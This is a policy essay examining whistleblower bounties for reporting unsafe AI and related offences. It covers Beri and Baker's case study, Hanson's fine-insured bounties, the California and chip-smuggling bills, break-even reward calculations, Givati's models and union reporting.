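James's alert offered AI workers no reward, but others have proposed paying for reports about AI. Beri and Baker designed an office that would pay for tips about AI companies, and a post on the LessWrong forum suggested paying anyone who proves that someone is doing dangerous AI work. Legislators have drafted rewards for reporting the related offences of violating privacy and smuggling AI chips.

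### Beri and Baker's 30 cases

Beri and Baker studied what leads people to report wrongdoing and what holds them back. They randomly selected 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia, which they used only for names. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on most cases, reading interviews and press reports, and recorded up to 58 facts about each. They left the entry blank when they could not tell what had motivated someone, so many of their figures are ranges or minimums.

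The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Nearly three-quarters took place in the United States. Fraud was the most common offence, at 23%, followed by safety violations at 20% (six cases). The whistleblowers were mostly well-educated men in mid-career at large organisations.

At least 87% appeared to act partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also held a grudge. Eight people (27%) had a financial motive. Some hoped for money from outside, such as a share of a fraud recovery, and others expected a benefit from their own employer, as an auditor might.

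The 27% is weak evidence of how well bounties work, because hardly any of the 30 could have earned one. Beri and Baker count four people who used a legal process that could have paid them. One of these, the Boeing quality manager John Barnett, had filed only a retaliation claim. The other three used the False Claims Act, and two of them succeeded. The cases therefore show that people will report wrongdoing without being offered a bounty, but not how many more would have reported with one. Beri and Baker base their support for rewards mainly on experiments, economic theory and the SEC's record.

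The main deterrents were social pressure (at least 47% of the whistleblowers), fear of retaliation (at least 43%) and doubt that anyone would act. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, and four people received death threats. But whistleblowing helped some careers, and 17% to 30% of the sample were better off afterwards.

Only four people in the sample tried to stay anonymous. Two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, had leaked US government secrets and were later identified. Beri and Baker think their sample understates the demand for anonymity, because anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous. They also suspect that distress leads people to make poor decisions about protecting themselves. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, 13 of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

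Beri and Baker acknowledge that all 30 reports succeeded. Moral conviction may have been just as common among people whose reports failed, or who knew about the wrongdoing and kept quiet. They tried to compare the whistleblowers with colleagues who had stayed silent, but the information was too incomplete to publish. With only 30 cases, each person shifts a percentage by more than three points. Some of their findings match those of studies without the bias towards famous cases. For example, British research also found that whistleblowers turn to more independent outsiders as they go on.

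### The office they propose

Beri and Baker start from the SEC's award share of 10% to 30% for their proposed AI whistleblower office. They suggest a higher share unless the fines are large enough to provide the extra incentive, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers by reporting and companies stand to gain a great deal from breaking the rules.

Beri and Baker's one firm limit is that the reward must be smaller than the sanction. If a company paid a $1 million fine and the whistleblower received $1.5 million, the two could stage a violation, report it and split the extra $500,000. They would also consider different terms for auditors and others who already have strong reasons to report.

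The office would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and it would need strong computer security to keep whistleblowers' names secret. This makes sense for an agency investigating companies whose models can hack, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Beri and Baker would ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence. They also suggest S visas for informants abroad. The United States grants these visas to foreigners who help with criminal investigations, but by law it can issue only 250 a year.

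An advice service would help people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit Karl Koch founded, already runs a small private version called Third Opinion, according to Ganz and Koch. Insiders can anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many of them succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has little reason to obey it. The office would therefore need enough skilled staff to reject bad tips, but the paper deals with attracting tips and does not cover how to investigate them.

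Beri and Baker also suggest that a programme could start with a few laws and add others gradually. If a government introduced very high fines and rewards all at once, companies might resist other rules more strongly, for example by arguing that a generous whistleblower programme makes compulsory audits unnecessary.

Whistleblower bounties for AI have three proposed uses: enforcing domestic AI regulation, controls on chip exports, and international agreements to limit AI development. Under an international agreement, an insider might reveal that a government was secretly training a model beyond the agreed limit. It is unclear who would pay the insider, since countries that break treaties rarely pay fines. In the United States, violating export controls already carries large penalties, and a bounty for reporting chip smuggling has come closer to becoming law than the other proposals.

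### Fine-insured bounties

An office like this can be slow, short of staff or unwilling to act. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed enforcing criminal law without relying on one. He set out the idea in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* and discussed it further in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, where he called it a fine-insured bounty system. It works as follows:

1. The legislature sets a fine for each offence. Almost every offence leads to a fine, and the main exception is the offence of having no insurance.
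2. Anyone can investigate, and the first person to prove the offence in court receives a bounty.
3. Everyone must have insurance that covers the largest fines they are likely to face, so that the money is there when a court orders payment.
4. Each insurer agrees terms with its customer, such as inspections in return for a lower premium, or a penalty if the insurer has to pay.

Hanson would set the fine at the harm from one more offence, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If skipping a safety test causes $25 million in harm on average and half of all offenders are caught, the fine should be at least $50 million.

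*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a LessWrong post, applied Hanson's system to AI. In its hypothetical example, Arkansas fines anyone $1,000 for trying to advance AI and pays the money to whoever turns them in. It might then be easier and safer for researchers to track down and report former colleagues than to build AI. The post calls the plan a "hare-brained scheme" and the $1,000 far too low. It also suggests that if the bounty were high enough, people would bring AI researchers into the state to collect it. The website Extinction Bounties has since developed the idea in a series of essays.

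An offence of advancing AI could cover a graduate student with a useful idea, so the proposal is easier to assess with a narrower one. Suppose a law requires frontier developers to run a particular safety test before releasing a model. The whole $50 million fine for skipping the test goes to the first person who proves the breach. As in the earlier example, a company gains $20 million by skipping it. The insurer inspects each customer and estimates how much it will have to pay out.

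| What the insurer finds | Chance that someone proves a breach | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| The company lets the insurer's auditors watch the test | 1% | $500,000 |
| The company keeps records but refuses audits | 4% | $2 million |
| The company cannot show that it ran the test | 50% | $25 million |

The insurer charges the expected payout plus its own costs and profit. The company with no proof of a test pays at least $24.5 million more than the company that accepts auditors, so skipping the test costs the company more than it gains. The deterrent depends on this difference in premiums, because if every company paid the same, insurance would remove the financial reason to run the test.

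Ruth now takes her evidence to court and proves that her employer skipped the test. The insurer pays her $50 million, compared with $5 million to $15 million under an SEC-style programme. No regulator has to approve the case. The insurer then raises the employer's premium or recovers part of the money from it under their contract.

Compulsory insurance also covers the bounty if the company cannot pay its fine. According to Extinction Bounties, few individuals or start-ups can find tens of millions of dollars. Its *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests jail as the fallback.

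#### Blackmail and collusion

A person with proof of an offence can threaten to use it unless the offender pays. If the whole $50 million fine went to Ruth, she would have little reason to accept less in secret, except to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. But if the government kept $30 million and paid Ruth $20 million, any secret payment between $20 million and $50 million would leave both her and the company better off. The company would still lose money, but the public would never learn that the model had not been tested. Competition among bounty hunters would limit such deals, since a company that buys one employee's silence may face the same demand from another.

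Paying the whistleblower the whole fine has the opposite weakness, because the company could ask a friend to report it and hand the money back. If the company is insured, this is even profitable, because the insurer pays the $50 million and the company and the friend can share it. A legislature could prevent this by keeping part of the fine, but that leaves more room for blackmail. An insurer could instead require the company to bear much of the loss, though a company without the money could not do so.

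#### Spying among colleagues

A $50 million prize would give every employee a reason to copy colleagues' messages and look for mistakes. Companies would probably respond by showing test results to fewer people, making it harder for staff to notice a dangerous model. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists chilling effects, collusion and false tips among the system's drawbacks.

England relied heavily on private rewards for catching criminals before it had a professional police force. In the 1750s, a London gang of "thief-takers" lured young men into robberies and then turned them in for the rewards. Texas revived private enforcement in 2021 with an abortion law that lets private citizens sue anyone who performs or assists a banned abortion and collect at least $10,000 if they win. An American legislature can therefore pay private citizens to enforce a law, but the Texas law has no insurance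 requirement and does not test the most unusual part of Hanson's plan.

#### Pricing the risk

Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have no such history for AI disasters. *Foom Liability*, a blog post on insuring against AI catastrophe, suggests a penalty of around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, if an AI seizes control of nuclear weapons but is shut down before it clearly harms anyone. The annual premium would be about $100 million if the chance of this happening in a given year is one in a hundred, and about $1 million if it is one in ten thousand, but nobody knows which is closer.

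The post adds that much higher penalties would leave only the wealthiest organisations able to work on the most advanced AI. It also says it is hard to define who would need insurance, because many people run copies of openly available models, and these copies are unlikely to be more dangerous than the originals.

The test in Ruth's example would be easier to insure because the fine is fixed and the insurer only has to check whether the company ran the test, not judge how dangerous the model is. But rival developers under the same commercial pressure might all skip the test in the same year, so claims could arrive together.

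No legislature appears to have taken up fine-insured bounties for AI. The insurance requirement is the easiest part to adopt, because a government could require developers to insure against fines while leaving investigations to a regulator. That would make ordinary whistleblower awards more certain to be paid without creating a market in private bounty hunting.

### A share of privacy fines in California

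California came closer to an ordinary award programme with AB 2021, a bill on privacy violations. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) enforces the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. According to Mayer Brown's *CalPrivacy Votes to Advance Three Legislative Proposals Impacting CCPA Compliance*, the agency voted in November 2025 to seek a programme that would share fines with whistleblowers and their lawyers, as an alternative to letting individuals sue companies. Assemblymember Pilar Schiavo introduced the bill in February 2026, as CalPrivacy (2026) announced.

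The agency was already receiving about 150 consumer complaints a week. It wanted tips from more senior and technically skilled people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026). A customer may notice that a company ignored her request to delete her data, but only someone inside the company is likely to know that engineers kept a copy to train a model.

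Mondaq reports that whistleblowers would receive 15% to 33% of the fines collected, depending on the importance of the information, the success of the case and how much they helped. The agency would calculate the share after other deductions, according to CalMatters' *AB 2021* (2026). A whistleblower would need a lawyer, and the agency could impose an additional penalty on the company to cover her legal fees. Employees, contractors and agents who suffered retaliation could sue within three years for reinstatement, back pay and, in some cases, punitive damages.

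The awards would probably have been modest. In 2025 the agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. A whistleblower in a similar case would have received about $200,000 to $445,000, before the other deductions.

The bill was about privacy, but it would have covered some harmful uses of AI at work. From January 2027, the agency's rules will require businesses that use software for significant decisions about people, such as hiring, to notify those people and often let them opt out. A recruiter who knew her company was secretly scoring job applicants could have reported it and earned an award. The nurses with the faulty triage software would have had no claim unless the hospital had also misused patients' data in a way the privacy law covers.

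AB 2021 appears to have died in committee. LegiScan's *CA AB2021* (2026) shows no action after 2 March, when the Assembly referred it to two committees. *Legislative Update & Authorization of CalPrivacy's Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2026) shows the bill still in committee on 1 May, and the Assembly had until 29 May to pass its own bills. To revive it, Schiavo or another legislator would have to reintroduce it in the next session.

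According to Mondaq, its supporters drew on recommendations by a state working group on frontier AI, which had identified whistleblower protection as a way to expose misconduct and systemic risks. SB 53 also followed the group's work, but California considered a bounty only for reporting misuse of personal data, not for reporting a model that could cause mass casualties.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled AI chips

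The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly because developers need large numbers of them to train powerful models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces the rules but struggles to detect violations. Lawfare describes a case in which the research firm TechInsights found that a chip in a Huawei AI processor appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TechInsights told TSMC, which reported the violation, but by then millions of chips had gone to China. The bureau is also reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about a violation. An employee with internal emails could provide that evidence.

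The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay bounties to employees who report smuggled chips. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect the jobs of people who report dangerous AI, but Senator Grassley failed to pass it by unanimous consent four months later.

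The text in the Congressional Record (2026) sets the award at 10% to 30% of the fine collected. Export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so a company that smuggled $30 million of chips could owe $60 million, and the whistleblower could receive between $6 million and $18 million. Unlike the SEC's programme, the scheme has no $1 million threshold, so a $200,000 fine could bring an award of $20,000 to $60,000.

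The sponsors also tried to address the fear that tips would go unread. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days, but could leave out sensitive information. People could report anonymously, but would have to swear to their information under penalty of perjury before receiving an award. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue directly in federal court for double back pay.

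Under the bill, the department "may" pay a whistleblower, so it could choose to pay nothing, but any award must be at least 10%. The bill describes the programme as rewarding tips that lead to fines or to the seizure of property, but it calculates awards only from fines. Someone whose tip led agents to a warehouse of smuggled chips could therefore earn nothing if no fine followed. The programme would pay only individuals, so a union could not claim an award.

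A whistleblower could receive no award even if a tip leads to government action. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling, according to Lau and colleagues. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. In November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which restricts what companies can sell to it. The listing may hurt Megaspeed badly, but it is not a fine, so a whistleblower whose tip led only to the listing would have earned nothing.

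*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, an issue brief from the AI policy research institute IAPS, argues that the programme would probably pay for itself, because the money would come from fines that the government might not otherwise collect. The bill would put those fines into a special fund to cover awards and running costs. The department could spend what was left on enforcement, and any money unspent at the end of the year would go to the Treasury.

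Representative Tom Kean introduced a House version of the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in 2025. The bill was pending in the House in June, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues listed four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers were trying to add to the annual defence bill, and this bill was not on the list. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it first.

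The bill would not help Ruth, because her company bought its chips legally. It is still the closest model for an AI safety bounty, and the Senate's approval suggests that senators accept, in principle, paying for tips about AI. But smuggling is much easier to define than unsafe development. An investigator can find out where a chip went and whether the seller had a licence. A bounty for unsafe AI would first need equally clear rules about testing and security.

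### Why some proposals stop at protection

Ganz and Koch's guide for legislators, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative published in July 2026, leaves out bounties, but some of its proposals for protecting whistleblowers go well beyond current law. They propose fining companies that retaliate a percentage of their revenue and holding the responsible managers criminally liable. They also want agencies that receive AI reports to have technical experts, and cite the European deadlines of seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback.

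Their plan could still make a victim of retaliation rich, because they would like these fines to go to the victim. They note that revenue in the AI industry often exceeds $5 billion a year. A fine of 1% of $5 billion would be $50 million, as much as Ruth received under the fine-insured bounty. California caps such fines at $10,000 per violation.

Ganz and Koch do not explain why they leave out a bounty. They know of the idea, since Koch commented on a draft of Beri and Baker's paper, and one of their guide's sources, Transparency International's principles for whistleblower laws, accepts rewards where they suit a country's circumstances. Their other recommendations suggest two possible reasons. They want to protect people who report a danger even if it breaks no law, and in those cases there would be no fine to share. They also believe that people stay silent mainly because they expect no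 one to act, which money alone would not change.

The second reason is weaker than it seems. An award programme can let a regulator fund investigators from fines, as the chip bill would, and a record of awards is public evidence that the regulator acts on tips. But this works only if there is a regulator that can impose penalties. Ganz and Koch say that an agency with the power to act is as important as protection, and most governments have yet to build one for AI.

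The current and former employees who signed the 2024 open letter did not ask for money either. They may have had other priorities while confidentiality agreements were keeping colleagues silent, but their not asking also fits Beri and Baker's finding that most whistleblowers have moral motives. British financial regulators remain the clearest public opponents of rewards.

### Private rewards and defence grants

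Private donors could also pay whistleblowers, without waiting for a law or a fine. The AI Whistleblower Initiative offers "Defense Grants For AI Whistleblowers" and helps insiders find lawyers, many of whom work without charge. The guide by Ganz and Koch does not give the grants' size, donors or eligibility conditions.

A defence grant helps a whistleblower pay for the consequences of reporting and, unlike a bounty, does not depend on a penalty. Its main advantage is timing, since Ruth would need a lawyer before she filed a report and perhaps money for rent soon afterwards, while an SEC award could take years. A grant could also help an engineer who reported a danger that broke no law. But a charity is unlikely to replace a $300,000 salary for long, let alone the equity of an engineer at a frontier developer.

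No private organisation appears to offer a bounty for reports of unsafe AI, and one that tried would face legal difficulties. Federal trade secrets law protects people who confidentially give information to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation. It does not protect someone who sells the same information to a private donor, who might also be a competitor or an investor betting against the company. A donor could avoid much of this risk by promising to pay only after a regulator had confirmed the report, without ever receiving the evidence. The donor could then reward reports that led to a recall or a delayed release but no fine, which none of the award programmes described here would do.

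## How large would an AI bounty have to be?

A reward from a donor or a government will bring in reports only if it is worth the risk. Someone who cares only about money should report if

p × s × F ≥ C

Here p is the chance that the government collects a penalty because of the report, F is the size of that penalty, s is the whistleblower's share of it, and C is what she loses by reporting. The left side is her expected bounty.

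Suppose C is $2 million, the award share is 30% and the chance of success is 10%. The fine must then be at least $2 million ÷ (0.3 × 0.1), or about $67 million, which would give her an award of $20 million. The award must be ten times her loss because she bears the loss whether or not the report succeeds, and it has only a 10% chance of succeeding.

The chance of success, p, is the product of several other chances. If the regulator has a 50% chance of investigating, a 40% chance of then proving a breach, and a 50% chance of collecting the fine and crediting her report, p is 10%. If p were as low as the SEC's 2024 ratio of one award recipient to about 230 tips, the fine would have to be about $1.5 billion. That ratio understates the chances of an insider with documents, because it counts every weak tip. If p were 18.5%, the chance of a settlement that Dey and colleagues calculated for qui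 tam suits, the fine would have to be $36 million.

If s were 10%, the bottom of the usual range, the required fine would rise from $67 million to $200 million. F is the money the government collects, which can be much less than the fine it announces, as Kim Gwang-ho found with Hyundai's penalty.

C includes lost pay and equity, legal bills and damage to health, minus anything a court later orders the employer to repay. Anonymity and anti-retaliation protection both reduce C. If a whistleblower has a 10% chance of receiving 30% of the fine, each dollar cut from C lowers the fine needed to offset C by about $33.

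### Delay, risk and conscience

The formula treats a dollar in five years as equal to a dollar today. If a whistleblower bears her whole loss at the start and could earn 5% a year on her money, a five-year wait like Kim's raises the required fine from $67 million to $85 million.

It also treats a 10% chance of $20 million as equal to $2 million in hand, which few people would accept. Economists often assume that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to her. On that assumption, an engineer with $4 million who stands to lose half of it would want an award of about $2 billion at a 10% chance of success, but only $6 million at a 50% chance. Wealthier people need less compensation for the same risk, so an engineer with $10 million who stands to lose $2 million would want about $66 million at the 10% chance. A legislature would therefore do better to improve the odds, by hiring investigators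 and writing clear rules, than to offer a larger award that is unlikely to be paid.

Moral motives reduce the bounty needed. If an engineer would accept a loss of $1.5 million to stop a dangerous release, the bounty only has to cover the remaining $500,000, and a fine of about $17 million is enough. Most of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied had moral motives, so the formula probably overstates the bounty that many AI safety staff would need. Rewards can also discourage some people from reporting, but *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* found that this effect was weaker among people who care more about others.

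### Maximum fines under AI laws

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a safety incident or breaking its own safety framework. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that penalizing a developer for breaking its own framework makes its voluntary promises binding.

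New York's RAISE Act covers similar failures. The amended text from the New York State Senate caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois set the same limits in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois also fines developers that fail to arrange an independent audit.

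The EU AI Act sets much higher limits on fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 99, national authorities can fine a company up to 7% of revenue or €35 million for a banned practice, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause significant harm. The limit for breaching the rules on high-risk systems, such as hospital triage software, is 3% or €15 million. For small companies, the limit under Article 99 is the lower of the two figures.

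The table shows what a 30% share of the maximum fine would be worth if these laws offered awards.

| Law and offence | Maximum fine | 30% award | Expected award at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, each later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | $90,000 |
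| EU AI Act, general-purpose model, company with $5 billion in revenue | $150 million | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| EU AI Act, banned practice, same company | $350 million | $105 million | $10.5 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system, hospital company with €300 million in revenue | €15 million | €4.5 million | €450,000 |

Only the European fines on a large developer could fund an expected award of $2 million. A company would need about $2.2 billion in revenue for a 3% fine to reach the required $67 million. The Commission would also have to fine close to the maximum, but it must consider how serious the breach was. If it fined the $5 billion company a tenth of the maximum, the expected award would be $450,000. The Commission could not begin enforcing these rules until August 2026, so nobody yet knows how large its fines will be.

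Ruth's employer could owe $1 million in California for its invented test result. A 30% award would be worth a year's pay to her if she were certain to succeed, and about five weeks' pay if she had a 10% chance. Under a rule like the SEC's, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, a single violation of SB 53 could not qualify for an award. A state could raise the total by proving several violations, but reaching $67 million would take 67 violations in California, or 23 in New York or Illinois.

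California legislators cut the maximum fine in their bill, SB 53, from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million when it amended the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For an engineer with $2 million to lose, the original fines would have been high enough only if her report had at least a 67% chance of success with a $10 million fine, or a 22% chance with a $30 million fine.

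To pay bounties, a state would have to change other provisions. All three state laws let only the attorney general sue for the fine, so a whistleblower could not bring a qui tam suit. Illinois pays the fines into a fund that its attorney general controls, according to the bill text, and legislators would have to set part of that money aside for whistleblowers.

### Engineers, nurses and warehouse workers

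For an engineer at a frontier developer, $2 million is a realistic value for C. Ganz and Koch cite median pay at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year. Someone earning that who reported her employer, spent a year out of work and then five years on half her old pay would lose about $1.95 million.

Some people have far more to lose. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity alone. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that Meta offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. This is one company's account of a competitor's offers, but a researcher who expected such an offer would have little interest in any bounty a regulator could pay.

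Pay in hospitals and warehouses is much lower, and so are the losses. Suppose a nurse earns $90,000, close to the US median for registered nurses, and a warehouse worker earns $40,000. The table gives the fine each would need at a 30% share and a 10% chance of success.

| Person and loss | C | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, one year without pay | $557,000 | $19 million |
| Engineer, one year without pay, then five years on half pay | $1.95 million | $65 million |
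| The same engineer, who also loses $2 million in vested equity | $3.95 million | $132 million |
| Researcher who loses a $100 million offer | $100 million | $3.3 billion |
| Nurse, three months without pay | $22,500 | $750,000 |
| Nurse, one year without pay, then five years on half pay | $315,000 | $10.5 million |
| Warehouse worker, three months without pay | $10,000 | $333,000 |
| Warehouse worker, one year without pay, then five years on half pay | $140,000 | $4.7 million |

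The shorter losses are more likely for nurses, because many hospitals compete to hire them and a former employer has little influence over the others. But a nurse in a town with one hospital may have to move or accept worse work. An engineer who wants to stay in frontier AI has only a few possible employers, and they talk to one another.

A warehouse worker needs a much smaller bounty than an engineer, but the fines for endangering him are also much smaller. In 2025 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could fine an employer at most about $165,000 for a wilful violation. If the agency paid awards, a 30% share would be about $50,000, more than a year's wages. With a 10% chance of success, the expected award is about $5,000, half of what he would lose in three months without pay. If he has no savings, an award several years later would not pay his rent in the meantime.

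In Europe, the nurses with the faulty triage software could have a stronger claim once the duties on high-risk systems apply. An expected award of €450,000 would cover even the larger loss in the table. But the AI Act lets each country decide whether its authorities can fine public bodies, so there might be no fine for a nurse at a public hospital to receive a share of.

### Givati's model

The break-even formula gives the reward one insider needs. Yehonatan Givati, a law professor at the Hebrew University, instead looked for the smallest reward that would still deter companies from breaking the law. He found that it depends on what the offender gains, what the whistleblower loses by reporting and how likely a true report is to succeed. In *Of Snitches and Riches* (2017), he points out that the rules the SEC and the tax authority use to set awards include none of these factors.

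Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a company gains $20 million by skipping a safety test and the fine is $50 million. Skipping the test stops being profitable once the company has a 40% chance of paying the fine. If half of all true reports succeed, the chance that an insider reports must be 80%. As a simplification, assume the company does not know how much its insider would lose by reporting, and every amount up to $2 million is equally likely. The expected bounty then has to be $1.6 million for an 80% chance that she reports. Since half of reports fail, the award has to be $3.2 million, which is 6.4% of the fine.

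If insiders could lose up to $4 million, the award would have to double from $3.2 million to $6.4 million. If the company gained $24 million by skipping the test, the award would have to be $3.84 million. If the fine were $100 million, a 20% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the company, so the award could fall to $1.6 million.

Givati therefore concludes that a minor offence may need a larger reward than a serious one. Laws often set low fines for minor offences, and a low fine deters only if the offender is very likely to pay it. The reward then has to be large enough to persuade more insiders to report, including those with more to lose.

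However, no reward can deter a company whose gain is larger than the fine. A developer that gains $20 million by breaking its safety framework and pays California $1 million is still $19 million better off, even if every employee reports it. Beri and Baker therefore recommend fines high enough to cancel the gain from breaking the law. Until a state has such fines, a bounty could expose violations but would do little to prevent them.

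Givati also concludes that different people should receive different amounts for the same information. A young employee at a start-up may need more than an older worker about to retire from a car factory, because she has more of her career to lose. By the same logic, an engineer should receive more than a nurse. A bounty set as a percentage of the fine doesn't reflect these differences, but it spares anyone from having to estimate what each whistleblower's career was worth.

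He also finds that the reward may have to rise if false reports are more likely to succeed. When honest companies can also be fined, they gain less by obeying the law. A larger reward restores the incentive to obey because it brings in more true reports than false ones.

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models the reward that is best for society, counting the harm to whistleblowers and to people who are falsely accused. The more a whistleblower stands to lose by reporting, the higher the best reward, up to a point. If reporting would ruin her, the best reward is zero, because preventing the offence does not justify the damage to her. It is also zero if false reports succeed too often. For AI models that could kill many people, a reward would probably still be justified at much greater personal losses than for tax evasion, because a report could prevent far more harm.

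### An upper limit on the award

A bounty can also be large enough for a company and an employee to profit by colluding. Beri and Baker's rule against this, that the award must be smaller than the fine, is too loose because a company that breaks the law also keeps its gain. Suppose skipping a test gains a company $20 million, the fine is $25 million and the award is 30% of the fine. The company loses $5 million, but an employee who colludes with it by reporting the violation collects $7.5 million, so together they gain $2.5 million. To prevent this, the award must be smaller than the fine minus the gain, which here is $5 million.

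Large awards could also make companies more secretive. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by Zheng and Lin Nan in which a manager discovers a safety flaw and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside. Managers share what they know when rewards are moderate but stop when rewards are very large, so the worker can neither fix the flaw nor report it. In *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018), a high enough reward for going to the government reduces internal reports, and the best reward balances the two effects.

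Both results come from theory, while Dey and colleagues found that larger rewards for qui tam suits did not reduce internal complaints.

### Paying when the fine is small or nobody has been hurt

A legislature could guarantee a minimum award whenever a report leads to a fine. A $900,000 minimum would pay a California whistleblower three times as much as a 30% share of the largest fine, which is $1 million. At a 10% chance of success, the expected award is $90,000, enough for a nurse or warehouse worker who finds a new job quickly, though SB 53 does not cover their employers. It would be far too little for an engineer at an AI company, and the minimum could not go much higher because it has to stay below the fine.

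A second option is a **fixed payment from a public fund** for any report the regulator confirms, whether or not anyone broke the law. The engineer with evidence that a lawful model helps people make bioweapons would then qualify. Her odds would also improve, since the regulator would only have to confirm the danger. If her chance of success rose to 50%, a $4 million payment would, on average, cover a $2 million loss.

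Frontier developers could pay for the bounties. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running the states' frontier AI laws, and a legislature could add a bounty fund to that charge. Five $4 million bounties a year would cost ten developers $2 million each, or 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year.

The objection is that a payment without a fine is much easier to abuse. An engineer could weaken a safeguard and let a colleague report it, and no fine would offset the $4 million payment. Officials would also have to decide whether a predicted danger was serious enough to deserve payment, with no court ruling to guide them. If they had complete discretion, an engineer could not know in advance whether she would be paid, and an uncertain payment does little to persuade someone already afraid for her job. The fund would therefore need published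 criteria and a right of appeal.

**Fines tied to revenue** avoid these problems because the whistleblower still receives a share of a penalty. A $67 million fine is about 1.3% of $5 billion in revenue. Ganz and Koch's proposed method for punishing retaliation could also apply to safety violations. Fines tied to revenue could also exceed what a developer gains from skipping a test, which the state fines often cannot.

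But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and billions from investors can train a powerful model, and 3% of its revenue is only $3 million. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising could owe billions for a minor error in a report. The EU deals with the first problem by allowing fines of up to €15 million for general-purpose models even when 3% of revenue is less, but that is still well short of $67 million. California and New York have cut their fixed limits, so a revenue-based fine would probably meet strong opposition there.

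Lawmakers could instead reduce C through **compensation for lost equity**. In the table above, restoring the engineer's $2 million in vested shares cuts the fine she needs from $132 million to $65 million. The employer would pay, so the government would need neither a large fine nor a fund. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably award lost equity under existing law, but an engineer who is unsure of this may not risk reporting unless a statute explicitly provides for it.

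A whistleblower must prove retaliation to get compensation, and a court would have to value shares that might be worth ten times as much, or nothing, by the time of the judgment. She could also lose money even if her employer doesn't retaliate. If an engineer holds $5 million in shares and her report cuts the company's value by a fifth, she loses $1 million. It would be hard to justify making the company repay her when every other shareholder lost money too, so only a bounty could cover such losses.

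## Could unions report unsafe AI and share in the bounty?

A whistleblower usually pays her own legal bills and risks her job. A union could take on some of that burden by making the report in its own name. American unions can already make such reports in many workplaces, and some have sued as relators under the False Claims Act. But the SEC and most other agency programmes pay awards only to individuals, and few of the people who build advanced AI belong to a union.

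### What a union adds

Suppose the nurses with the faulty triage software have a union. No nurse has seen more than one or two patients with sepsis wait too long, which a manager could blame on a busy shift. The union asks all 400 emergency nurses and finds 30 such cases in six weeks. It pays a doctor to review them and sends the results to the health regulator under its own name. If the hospital fires the nurse who started the count, the union still has the evidence and can continue without her.

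Keeping a worker's name off the report matters because courts seldom let workers sue anonymously. *Written Testimony of Francisco Diez* (2025) argues for a New York bill on behalf of a network of campaign groups. It cites a 2013 case in which a federal court refused to let pizza restaurant workers use pseudonyms, even though they had evidence that the owners had threatened to call immigration officers and had sometimes done so.

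Diez also cites a 2016 survey by workers' rights groups, which found that 61% of workers who complained to their employer suffered retaliation, as did 80% of those who went to a government agency and 89% of those who took group action. The rights groups probably hear more often from people whose complaints went badly, but the 89% figure still suggests that acting together does not protect workers unless the employer cannot tell who they are.

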